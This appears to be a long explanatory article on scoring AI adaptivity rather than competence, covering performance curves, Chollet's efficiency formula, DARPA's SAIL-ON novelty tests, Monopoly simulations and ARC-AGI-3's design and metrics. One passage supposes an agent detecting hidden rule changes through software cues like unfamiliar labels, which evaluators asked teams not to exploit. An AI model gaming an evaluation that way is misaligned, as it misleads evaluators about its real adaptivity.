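# Measuring adaptivity rather than competence in AI evaluations

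## What an adaptivity score measures and why it was proposed

Most tests of artificial intelligence are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The share of tasks a system gets right is a competence score, which measures how well it performs under fixed, known conditions. An adaptivity score measures how the system's performance responds when conditions change, such as when a game gets a new rule, a software tool stops answering, or the system meets a kind of task it has never seen. Depending on the test, the score might record how far performance falls, how quickly it recovers, or how much practice the system needs before it performs adequately.

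The distinction between adaptivity and competence matters more now that companies run language models as agents, programs that take long series of actions with tools and a memory. If an agent works in one office for months, some of the rules it started with will probably change.

### One performance curve

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to decide refund requests, and the agent gets 80% of them right. The shop then changes its refund policy without telling the agent, though the agent is still told whether each decision was right or wrong. Its success rate drops to 40%, then climbs to 72% over the next 30 requests and levels off.

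A performance curve plots the success rate against the number of requests. Any single request either succeeds or fails, so a tester gets a success rate such as 40% by repeating the run many times and averaging the results. Many adaptivity scores are read from such a curve.

| Quantity | How to read it off the curve | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the drop | level before the change minus lowest level after it | 80 − 40 = 40 points |
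| Recovery time | tasks between the change and a stated target level | 30 tasks to reach 72% |
| Final level | level at which the curve flattens | 72%, or nine tenths of the old level |
| Share of the loss regained | climb divided by drop | 32 / 40 = 80% |
| Cumulative loss | area between the old level and the curve | about 7 extra failures in 30 tasks |

The last row assumes that the agent's success rate climbs steadily. The agent then averages 56% over the 30 requests and gets about 17 right, compared with 24 at its old rate.

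Recovery time depends on the target, so a tester who chooses it carelessly can get very different results from the same run. In a run where the agent improves steadily, it passes 60% after about 19 requests and reaches 72% after 30, but never gets back to 80%.

An ordinary competence score would capture almost none of this. Over all 60 requests, 30 before the change and 30 after, the agent scores 68%, the same as an agent whose accuracy stays at 68% throughout.

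Civil engineers faced these problems first. Poulin and Kane (2021), in *Infrastructure Resilience Curves*, reviewed 273 publications on power grids, water systems and other infrastructure, and traced the curve to a 2003 paper by Bruneau and colleagues. The field usually calls it a "resilience curve", but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve" because the vertical axis normally shows performance. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, sorts the measures taken from the curve into magnitudes, durations, areas and rates. None of them can replace the whole curve. Poulin and Kane cite warnings from several engineers that curves with quite different shapes can give the same summary number. For example, an agent that fell to 56% and stayed there would lose about 7 requests in 30, as the refund agent did, without ever improving.

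Real curves from language models look much like the invented one. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a series of cases from fields such as finance and healthcare. In each case the model picked one of four actions, and a hidden rule determined which was best. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. A new factor replaced one of the relevant factors, and the effect of another was reversed. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, the six models that had been doing better than chance lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. At the end, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

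The other two models had no significant drop. They had been near chance all along, so their scores had little room to fall, and ranking the eight models by smallest drop alone would put the two worst performers at the top. Averaging over whole runs also hides much of the drop. When Wang and colleagues removed the rule change, the average score rose by only 6.2 points, far less than scores fell at the moment of change.

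*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) covers 20 models in 18 environments, and its results follow a similar pattern. In its 24-task series, models that accumulated experience improved steadily except for drops at the ninth and seventeenth tasks, from which they recovered.

### Robustness and recovery

Suppose a second refund agent falls from 80% to 76% after the policy change and stays there. It has learned nothing, but it outperforms the first agent at every point after the change, perhaps because its decisions hardly depended on the part of the policy that changed. This agent shows robustness, the ability to keep performance up after a disturbance without learning anything new. The first agent shows recovery, which means regaining performance after a drop by changing behaviour. The size of the drop mostly reflects robustness, the climb mostly reflects recovery, and the final level reflects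 both.

*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that some non-adaptive agents were robust to rule changes because their approach happened not to depend on the details that changed. Testers in this line of work therefore also run a baseline agent, which cannot adapt, through the same change. If it does as well as the agent being tested, the change did not require adaptation.

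A system can also recover well without being robust. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes trained systems that got going again from many kinds of disturbed starting position but failed when noise or an outside force persisted. It also describes systems for which the reverse was true.

Recovering performance doesn't prove that an agent has learned, either. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested agents that help operators manage congestion on a power grid. One of their test programs corrupts the agent's readings at random, for about half an hour of grid time on average. They measure robustness by the reward the agent loses and how often it chooses a different action, and resilience by the depth and length of the dip in reward. These measures are sensible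 for a grid operator, but after such a brief fault, performance can recover simply because the fault has ended, so a tester needs a lasting change to tell whether the agent has learned.

Tjhay and colleagues had a partly legal motive. The European Union's AI Act calls for robustness in high-risk systems but, as they point out, provides no method for quantifying it.

Robustness is also limited because engineers build it against disturbances they can describe in advance. This limit leads to the main argument for scoring adaptivity. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) distinguishes robustness, which deals with known uncertainties such as measurement errors, from resilience, which starts from the assumption that something unforeseen will happen.

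### Chollet's argument against scoring skill alone

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the best-known case for measuring adaptation in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He starts by observing that skill at a task suggests a broader ability to learn in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and we can fairly assume that they could learn many other things. We can't assume the same of a chess program. The methods behind IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, carried over only to similar board games.

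Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a task without making it more adaptable. They can build knowledge of the task into the system, which he calls supplying priors, or they can supply more training data. His example of the second method is a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and answers each new situation with the response to the most similar stored one. Given unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would be no better than before at handling situations outside its stored examples.

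His real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people well below champion level found strategies within days that beat it reliably. It played a simplified version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

A high score on a task the developers knew about is little evidence of how a system will handle situations nobody planned for. An engineer who has seen the test can work out a solution beforehand and build it into the program, which then looks adaptive even though the engineer did the adapting. Chollet therefore wants tests of what he calls developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. Adding more tasks to a benchmark does not help if the developers know all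 of them in advance.

The examples are old, and AI has changed a great deal since 2019, but the argument that skill does not entail adaptivity does not depend on them. The argument leaves open the empirical question of whether the two usually go together in current systems.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

In place of skill, Chollet proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. Stripped down, his formula is:

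$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \; w \cdot \theta \cdot \frac{G}{P + E}$$

Here θ is the level of skill the system reaches on a task, and *w* is the value someone places on reaching it. *P* is the system's prior knowledge, and *E* is its experience. *G* is the generalization difficulty, meaning how far the task departs from what the system already knew and what it saw during training. The full version also averages over the courses of training a system might go through, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower.

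He measures information by the length of the shortest program that does a job, and expresses *P*, *E* and *G* as fractions of the shortest program that solves the task well enough. *P* is the fraction already present in the system at the start. *E* is the relevant new information that practice supplies. *G* is the fraction still missing given both the starting system and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

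In an invented example, systems A and B reach the same skill on the same task. A began with 60% of the solution built in and took 30% from practice, which left 10% to work out. B began with 20% built in and also took 30% from practice, which left 50%. A's fraction is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, and B's is 0.5 / 0.5, or 1. A competence test would score them equally, but the formula gives B a score nine times A's. A's built-in knowledge lowers its score in two ways. It increases the denominator, and it reduces the numerator because the task departs less from what A already knew.

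Nobody can apply the formula as written, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that does a job, so practical tests use substitute measures. Chollet advises comparing systems that can learn the same range of tasks and start with similar knowledge, and seeing which needs less experience to reach a fixed level of skill. His ARC puzzles follow this plan, and a later version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), counts the moves a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen.

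*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy, which a competence score would rank together, differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. But that figure comes from comparing cost with performance, so it is only loosely related to the information in the formula.

The refund agent's recovery time is a rough version of the same idea, because it measures how much experience the agent uses to reach a fixed target level. The difference is that the agent starts with an old rule that is now partly false, and the formula has no separate term for outdated knowledge. Such knowledge can persist. In 36.3% of the relevant runs, the models that Wang and colleagues tested described the rule identically before and after it changed.

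### When competence is the right measure

Chollet grants that task performance is "a perfectly appropriate and effective measure" when the only goal is to handle the task as specified. Someone who only wants a machine that plays chess, for example, should measure how well it plays chess. He objects to using task performance to measure systems that must handle changes in the task, or situations their makers did not plan for, without further human help.

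Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, take the case for specialists further. They argue that, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on protein folding will beat one that must also fold laundry. But they too would score AI by how fast it learns new tasks. They disagree with Chollet about using humans as the yardstick and about calling human intelligence "general", which they think it is not. They prefer speed of learning to a checklist of skills partly because speed can be measured and the checklist would never be complete.

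That last argument is only partly right, because someone still has to choose the tasks on which to time the learner, and that choice can decide the result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this objection to the ARC puzzles, arguing that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) notes that a very large fixed system could in principle learn a wide range of tasks during training and do well on all of them without adapting to any. Competence would also be enough for a user whose work stays inside that range. But it is hard to know where the range ends, and a competence score measured inside it doesn't show this.

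### Where the tests come from, and what to ask of them

Three research traditions supply most of the tests. In game-novelty competitions, the rules of a game change while a system is playing it, as in a programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2019 to 2023. In continual learning, researchers give a system one task after another and check what it gains and forgets. Resilience engineering is the study of how infrastructure and organisations hold up under disturbances, including ones they weren't designed to handle.

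A score meant to measure adaptivity may not do so. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which Chollet co-wrote, criticizes much work on generalization for measuring changes in raw performance and neglecting the process of adaptation. Even a score that records improvement can mislead. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tracked systems as they received evidence against an old rule, and found one method that improved at each step but still finished low. Part of its large gain may only have reflected how badly it was doing when the rule changed. *Continual-ARC* (2026) points out that a test that measures learning only once cannot distinguish a memorized answer from a more abstract skill.

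The other question is whether an adaptivity score predicts safety. *Not a Number*, by Burnell, Burden and colleagues, describes two hypothetical self-driving cars with similar success rates. One is nearly perfect in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in fog, while the other crashes occasionally, seemingly at random. An operator could keep the first car off the road in fog but would have no similar way to prevent the second car's crashes. Two systems with equal adaptivity scores could differ in the same way, because an average recovery time doesn't show which mistakes a system made while it was recovering. Seven wrong doses of a drug are more harmful than seven wrong refunds. Chollet himself calls for measuring how success on a benchmark relates to success on real-world tasks. For safety, that means comparing the scores with what happens after release.

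## Designing a change that the system's developers could not prepare for

To test adaptivity, a tester has to change the conditions a system works under. The change must matter to the task, and the tester must keep it secret from the system's developers. Otherwise, as Chollet pointed out, the developers could do the adapting themselves.

### Eight types of change

DARPA's novelty programme, SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), defined novelty as a situation that violates the stated or unstated assumptions in an agent's model of the world. *NovPhy* (2023) lists this definition alongside several rival ones. The definition covers a very wide range of changes, so the programme's researchers sorted them into eight types. Holder and colleagues give the final list, with a chess example for each type. The table's last column adds invented equivalents for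 the refund agent.

| Type | What changes | Chess example | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | things that don't act by themselves | the board gets more columns | the shop starts selling gift cards |
| Agents | others who act | the opponent uses a new opening strategy | a reseller starts filing claims |
| Actions | how others behave | the opponent takes more time per move | customers answer questions days late |
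| Relations | fixed relationships between things | rooks and bishops swap starting positions | some items become refundable only as a set |
| Interactions | what happens when things affect each other | capturing a piece also removes one of your own | approving a refund cancels the customer's other orders |
| Environment | conditions that don't depend on any one thing | all pieces move forward one square every three turns | all claims expire after a week |
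| Goals | what others are trying to achieve | a player must capture one of each type of piece to win | the shop now cares more about keeping customers than saving money |
| Events | sequences that nobody directly causes | captured pieces return after a delay | refused claims reopen after ten days |

A tester can use the list to check which types of change a test covers. Developers who have prepared an agent for new products may not have prepared it for claims that reopen, and a test that draws all its changes from one type could miss this.

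The type of a change is a poor guide to how much it matters. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, give an example from Monopoly, where a player must own every property of one colour before building houses on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, are both blue. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, each becomes the only property of its colour, so its owner can build there at once. If both turn lime green, an agent can keep playing exactly as before.

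### Keeping the evaluators apart from the designers

Before SAIL-ON, the people who designed an agent often also evaluated it, so the changes in the test could hardly surprise them. The programme had six teams build tests and ten build agents, with what Holder and colleagues call a firewall between the two groups.

Even when individual changes are kept secret, a developer can guess what might change in Monopoly and write special code for each possibility. This is one reason to test in several domains, since code for unusual dice is useless in Angry Birds. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight types of change in three domains, plus a separate military domain. The domains included Minecraft, image recognition and CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

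The Monopoly tests ran on GNOME, a simulator that Kejriwal and Thomas demonstrated in 2020. An outside team's agent plays a series of games against three opponents that follow fixed, hand-written strategies. The first games are ordinary, and the developers don't know how many there will be. The simulator then applies a change at the start of every remaining game.

The simulator's code handles game events in separate functions, and evaluators can replace one with another that takes the same inputs. For example, they can swap the function that pays a player $200 for passing Go for one that charges a wealth tax. The agent's program still runs, but the agent has to work out from play that it now loses money when it passes Go.

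Raising the number of dice in Monopoly from two to between three and five has consequences that are easy to miss. With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk next, by rolling two ones. With three or more dice this can't happen, because the lowest possible roll is three. Neighbouring properties of one colour therefore earn less, while a full set of railroads still earns well, and an adaptive agent could change what it buys. The evaluators can also draw a new number of dice for every game, so that learning to play with one new number is not enough.

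Kejriwal and Thomas used about 45 to 50 changes in their evaluations and kept the program that generated them secret. Developers got a public example generator to practise on, and the evaluators occasionally released a few of the changes they had used. This helped the teams improve, but each release also gave them some idea of what the evaluators tended to change.

An agent might also detect a change through the software, by spotting an unfamiliar label in the game's data before the change has affected play. The evaluators asked teams not to exploit such cues, and Kejriwal and Thomas concede that "an element of good faith is always necessary". Conversely, an agent might crash because its code doesn't recognise a new colour, which would look like a failure to adapt. To reduce this risk, the evaluators ran each agent for a trial period before the formal test.

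### Checking that the change matters

A candidate change may have no effect. Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer (2023), in *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation*, describe a way to test for this. A developer writes a formal description of the game, and a program generates a hundred or more altered versions of it. The developer picks a promising one, builds it into the game, and runs a baseline agent with and without it. If the agent's results barely differ, the developer revises the change or drops it. The process took two to four hours per change, not counting the time spent writing the formal description.

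Their baseline agent for Monopoly won about 69% of its ordinary games. They rated a change as highly viable if it moved this win rate by more than 9% in either direction, and 11 of their 12 Monopoly changes did. Giving players $1,000 for passing Go cut the baseline's win rate by about a fifth. Charging them $500 for passing Go raised it by 4 to 5%, so they rated that change as medium viability.

But a large effect can also mean that the change has ruined the game. When players had to pay rent only if the property's owner was in jail, the baseline's win rate fell by 99.9%. A better agent might have adapted, or perhaps hardly anyone went bankrupt, so few games could be won. Kejriwal and Thomas ran into this problem when a change left only two colours on the board and some games never ended. By contrast, one of the changes that Bercasio and colleagues made to the shooting game VizDoom looks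 learnable. It turned the player an extra 15 degrees to the left after every rotation. The baseline's win rate dropped from 99.1% to zero, but a player who noticed the extra turn could allow for it.

Bercasio and colleagues list three conditions that a useful change should meet. It should be relevant (it affects performance), noticeable (the agent observes something different) and controllable (it rewards some ways of playing more than others). Running a baseline agent tests only for relevance. To show that a change is controllable, a tester needs to find a player who copes with it better than the baseline does.

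### How ARC-AGI-3 keeps its games new

*ARC-AGI-3* puts a system into games it has never seen, with no instructions, rather than altering a familiar game. Its designers needed many games that differ from existing video games and from each other, so they set up a small studio where people make them. The games assume only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and can collide. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions like green for "go", and the designers keep the games' informal names private because a name could hint at the goal.

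To check whether two games are distinct, the designers ask whether a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. This is close to Chollet's use of program length to measure how much of a task is new.

The 50% threshold is lenient, though. Suppose each game has a 500-line solution with no wasted code. The pair fails only if a program of 500 lines or fewer can solve both, so the second game must require almost nothing beyond the first. If the games share 400 lines of logic and need another 100 each, the joint program has 600 lines and the pair passes, even though the games have most of their logic in common.

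The designers then use automated players to check that games are hard to win by luck. A program plays each game at random for up to a million steps, and it must not solve any level after the first. The designers also map the positions a player can reach and estimate the chance that random play solves a level, which should be no more than 1 in 10,000. They are less strict about the first level, which serves as a tutorial. In one public game, random play solves the first level 1 time in 355.

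Finally, ten members of the public try each game. A game qualifies only if at least two of them independently complete every level on their first encounter with it. Otherwise it goes back to its developer, who can watch recordings to see where people got stuck. 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and 135 games made it into the published and hidden sets. This testing shows that people can solve the games without special training, but not that a typical person can solve all of them, since a game can qualify even if eight of its ten testers fail.

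Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used to test commercial models over the internet, and 55 are fully private and used for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately have little overlap with them in how they work. The designers never report public-game scores on their official leaderboard. To show why, they released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

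### How hidden puzzles became familiar

The public and hidden games deliberately differ because of what happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In those tests, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and official scores came from hidden puzzles, so memorizing the public answers did not help.

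However, the hidden puzzles resembled the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could exploit this. A model generates more puzzles of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. After millions of puzzles, almost any hidden puzzle will be similar to one the model has trained on, so the model needs to adapt very little to solve it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "knowledge overfitting".

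The most direct evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles store each colour as a number, but the prompt did not mention ARC or the colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. It had almost certainly learned this code in training.

This shows that the model knew ARC material well, but not that the hidden puzzles had leaked or how much of its score came from familiarity. Public puzzles use the same code, so a model could learn it without anyone intending it to, and the designers say the overfitting may have been incidental.

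*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles reached 91.25% in December 2026, up from 24.03% a year earlier. The 2025 winner had already made heavy use of artificially generated puzzles. Better adaptation and denser practice could both produce such a rise, and we can't distinguish them from the score alone.

Preparation can also carry over to games that the developers have not seen, if those games are close enough to their examples. The ARC-AGI-3 team hired researchers to build harnesses, the software around a model that supplies its prompts and tools, using three public games. They then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. One harness took Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, and left it at 0% on another. Neither game is among the three listed as the researchers' targets, so the harness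 apparently did transfer to one of them, although *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on seen games does not translate to unseen ones.

### The cost of secrecy

Hiding the changes stops developers from preparing for them, but it also prevents other scientists from checking the results. A reviewer who can't see the changes can't judge whether they were fair, whether an agent could have adapted to them, or whether a software fault explains a low score. Holder and colleagues list this problem among the lessons of SAIL-ON, but still consider the secrecy essential.

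Testing commercial models is also difficult because the evaluator has to send the hidden tasks to the company's servers. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC tests, requires companies to agree not to keep the data, and acknowledges that some risk of a leak remains. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because the hidden tasks would have been subject to a data retention requirement. This kept the tasks secret but left ARC Prize with no verified score to publish at that point.

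Evaluators can partly solve this problem by publishing changes after using them, as the Monopoly evaluators did with some of theirs. Reviewers can then inspect the old changes while the evaluators write new ones. But scores from different rounds are comparable only if the new changes are about as hard as the old ones, and nobody has a reliable way to ensure that in advance.

### Predicting how hard a change will be

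How difficult a change is depends on the agent facing it. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) classifies changes by whether they make the best solution more complex, less complex or about as complex for a given agent. In one of its grid worlds, a yellow key opens a door until the rules change, and then only a blue key does. An agent that tries every key it finds would barely be affected, while one that has learned to fetch the yellow key would have to unlearn that behavior. A change in a complicated game is also not necessarily hard. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) treats complexity as a property of the whole space of possibilities and difficulty as a property of one change within it.

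Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, tried to predict difficulty without reference to any particular agent. Their idea is that a change is hard if it leaves fewer ways to win, or if the remaining ways differ a lot from the old ones. In simplified form:

$$D = \frac{(N_{\text{old}} - N_{\text{new}}) + \sum d}{\max(N_{\text{old}},\, N_{\text{new}})}$$

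*N* is the number of winning sequences of actions before or after the change. Each *d* is the distance from an old winning sequence to the nearest new one, ranging from 0 (identical actions) to 1 (actions as different as possible). The full version first groups the sequences by length.

Suppose there are 100 ways to win before a change and 60 after it, and the 60 distances average 0.2. Then *D* is (40 + 12) / 100, or 0.52. If the change instead raises the number of ways to win to 130, and 100 distances average 0.1, *D* is (−30 + 10) / 130, or about −0.15. Nikonova and colleagues call a change easy if *D* is zero or less, medium if it is above zero and up to 0.3, and hard if it is above 0.3.

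They tried this on 12 changes to a clone of Angry Birds. To estimate the ways to win, they had 50 agents play at random for 100 rounds with and without each change. Then they tested each change on more than 1,000 levels, using agents designed to handle novelty. On average these agents passed 39.5% of levels after the changes predicted to be easy, 38.7% after the medium ones and 22.1% after the hard ones.

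Nikonova and colleagues' conclusion that the method predicts difficulty with high accuracy seems too generous, because easy and medium changes hardly differ in those averages. The groups look better separated when measured by how much each change altered the pass rate, with average falls of about 1% for easy changes, 11% for medium and 19% for hard. Most of that separation comes from two changes, an "easy" one that raised the pass rate by 20% and a "hard" one that cut it by 35%. Without them, the average falls are about 8%, 11% and 12%.

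The method also needs random play to succeed fairly often. Fifty agents playing 100 rounds each make 5,000 attempts. On an ARC-AGI-3 level where random play wins at most 1 time in 10,000, all of those attempts would more likely than not fail. So the method fails on the games that designers have protected against lucky wins. For now, a tester has to run baseline agents or people on a change to find out how hard it is.

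### Novelty for a model that has read the internet

A SAIL-ON agent had trained on ordinary versions of its games, so evaluators had a good idea of what it had seen before. This is much harder to know about a language model. In the chess table above, swapping the rooks and bishops produces one of the 960 starting positions of Chess960, a variant that Bobby Fischer introduced in 1996. Captured pieces also return to the board in another variant, crazyhouse. A model trained on much of the internet has very probably read about both variants.

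*NovelGym* (2024) treats novelty as relative to the agent, so the same change can be new to one system and familiar to another. On that view, a tester who can't inspect a model's training data can't be sure that any change is new to that model.

An unannounced rule change can still surprise the model. A model that knows Chess960 may go on assuming the standard rules in the current game. The change counts as novelty under SAIL-ON's definition because it violates the agent's assumptions, but not under Chollet's stricter standard, because the model has already met the variant. SAIL-ON's definition is probably enough for the refund agent, since the shop needs it to notice that the refund policy has changed, whether or not the model has read about similar policies. A claim that a system can handle situations nobody foresaw needs to meet Chollet's standard, and evidence for that is much harder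 to get.

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to meet the stricter standard. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% on the semi-private games in one of two test setups, and called the model "meaningful progress towards generalization". Since those games deliberately differ from the public ones, practice on public lookalikes is a less convincing explanation for the score than it was for scores on the earlier puzzles. Still, outsiders can't compare the semi-private games with everything the model trained on. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

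Testers can at least check a model's reasoning for knowledge that the prompt didn't supply, such as Gemini's colour code. Such knowledge is good evidence that the material was familiar, but its absence proves little, because a model can use knowledge without writing it down.

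## Scoring detection and recovery after a hidden rule change

Once a tester has found a change that matters and kept it secret, they have to score how the agent responds. SAIL-ON needed scores that would work for Monopoly, Angry Birds and image recognition, so its researchers settled on a standard trial and eight metrics. Three metrics cover whether the agent notices the change and five cover how well it performs afterwards, and an agent can do well on one group and badly on the other.

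### How a trial runs

A Monopoly trial lasts 100 games. It begins with ordinary games, and the unannounced rule change then applies to all the rest. The evaluators record who wins each game. The agent must also signal when it is confident that something has changed, and Kejriwal and Thomas use this signal to score whether and how quickly it noticed.

The evaluators also test a baseline agent, whose results show how much the change hurts a competent player who carries on as before.

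After each trial, the evaluators erase what the agent has learned, so that the rule change is new to it in the next trial. They run many trials because the result of a single game of Monopoly depends heavily on the dice. They also vary when the rule changes, so that an agent can't score well just by reporting a change at a fixed time.

### Detection

Holder and colleagues define three detection metrics. In the table's example, the rule changes at game 41 in each of ten trials. The agent reports the change at game 46 in six trials, raises a false alarm at game 30 in one, and reports nothing in the other three.

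| Metric | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected trials | share of trials in which the agent reports a change after it happens and not before | 60% |
| Delay | games played under the new rules before the report, counting only correctly detected trials | 5 games |
| False alarms | share of trials in which the agent reports a change before there is one | 10% |

Asking the agent after every game whether the rules have changed, and counting how often it is right, doesn't work as a measure of detection. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, shows why with an Angry Birds experiment in which each trial had 10 to 20 ordinary games followed by 100 changed ones. One agent never correctly detected a particular change, and its accuracy was 16%. Another agent, facing a different change, correctly detected it in 54% of trials with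 no false alarms, but its accuracy was only 14%, because it took about 53 games to notice the change and each of those games counted as an error.

A tester needs to measure false alarms, missed changes and detection delay together. An agent that waits a long time before reporting anything will raise few false alarms but have a long delay. An agent that reports only the most obvious changes can have a short delay despite missing the rest, because delay is calculated only from trials in which the agent detected the change.

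### Performance after the change

The five reaction metrics come from two formulas:

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{\text{agent's performance after the change}}{\text{baseline's performance before the change}}$$

$$\text{PTI} = \frac{\text{agent's performance after the change}}{\text{agent's performance after} + \text{baseline's performance after}}$$

Performance here means the task's usual measure, such as the share of games won. If novelty reaction performance (NRP) is 1, the agent does as well under the new rules as the baseline did under the old ones. Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the agent and the baseline under the new rules. A PTI of 0.5 means they do equally well, and a PTI of two thirds means the agent does twice as well. The evaluators calculate both scores over all the games after the change and over the first tenth of them. They also calculate PTI over the last tenth.

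Suppose the baseline wins 60% of its games before a rule change and 30% after it. Agent A also wins 60% before the change. It wins 35% in the first tenth of the games after the change, recovers to 60% by the last tenth, and averages 50% across all the games after the change. Agent B wins 90% before the change, then falls to 55% and stays there.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate before the change | 0.60 | 0.90 |
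| Average win rate after it | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Win rate in the last tenth | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Overall NRP | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Overall PTI | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| PTI, first tenth | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| PTI, last tenth | 0.67 | 0.65 |

A has recovered completely, while B has lost more than a third of its win rate and regained none of it. B still has the higher overall NRP because the formula doesn't include B's own starting level, and B started so far ahead that even its reduced win rate is close to the baseline's original one. B also ranks first on overall PTI. A ranks first on PTI over the last tenth, but only because it ends with the higher win rate. If A had recovered to 54% instead of 60%, B would rank first on that metric too.

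The scores correctly favor B for someone who only wants to win the most games over this stretch, but they don't measure recovery. To measure recovery, a tester can compare PTI at the start and at the end. PTI rises from 0.54 to 0.67 for A and doesn't change for B.

Pinto and colleagues proposed a more direct metric, which compares the agent's first and last games after the change. It divides performance in the last games by the sum of performance in both sets. On this metric, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.50. Its weakness is that an agent can score 0.50 either by never adjusting or by adjusting immediately. The metric is not among SAIL-ON's final eight metrics, and DARPA's lifelong-learning programme abandoned a recovery metric of its own.

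NRP also depends on whether the change makes the task easier or harder. Pinto and colleagues used an earlier version of NRP, in which 0.5 meant matching the baseline's performance before the change. After a change that made Angry Birds easier, one agent scored 0.52 even though it did slightly worse over the last games than a baseline that made no attempt to adapt (its PTI was 0.49). After a change that made the game much harder, another agent scored only 0.12, although its final PTI of 0.74 means it did almost three times as well as the baseline.

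### NovGrid's metrics

Unlike SAIL-ON, *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) includes a recovery time among its metrics. NovGrid is a set of small grid worlds for agents that learn by trial and error, including the one in which a blue key replaces a yellow one. Balloch and colleagues trained an agent in that world for 500,000 steps with a standard learning method, changed the key, and trained it for another 500,000.

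| NovGrid metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | reward under the new rules before any learning, minus a random agent's reward | 0.05 |
| One-shot adaptive performance | reward after one episode under the new rules | 0.22 |
| Adaptive efficiency | steps until the reward levels off | about 300,000 |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | level at which the reward settles, minus a random agent's reward | 0.8 |

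"Resilience" here means robustness, since the agent has learned nothing at that point. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a later dissertation by Balloch, redefines it as the agent's best performance before the change minus its performance after the change without adaptation. Suppose a random agent gets 0.10 and a trained agent falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The trained agent's resilience is 0.20 on the old definition (0.30 − 0.10) and 0.30 on the new one (0.60 − 0.30). If it falls only to 0.50, the figures are 0.40 and 0.10. Because a more robust agent scores higher on the old definition and lower on the new one, readers need to check which definition a result uses.

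Adaptive efficiency has a similar problem to SAIL-ON's delay. The dissertation's comparison of 11 exploration methods calculates this metric only for runs that levelled off both before and after the change, so a method that usually fails but is occasionally quick could look efficient. The dissertation also uses a combined score, which adds the final reward before the change to the area under the reward curve after it. If we use the average win rate as the area, B gets 0.90 + 0.55 = 1.45 and A gets 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. B's higher win rate before the change raises its score even more directly than it does with NRP.

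Metrics based on a drop in performance can also miss a failure to adapt. In one of the dissertation's tests, lava that used to be deadly became safe to cross, which opened a shorter route to the goal. DreamerV2, a well-known learning agent, never found that route, but its old one still worked, so its performance didn't drop. To spot this kind of failure, a tester needs to know how well an agent could do under the new rules.

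### Monopoly in 2021

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports results on these metrics from one of SAIL-ON's early evaluations, for the agent that did best on most measures. The evaluation used an older classification with three types of change. Class changes add new kinds of objects or actions, attribute changes alter values such as rents, and representation changes move properties around the board or regroup their colours.

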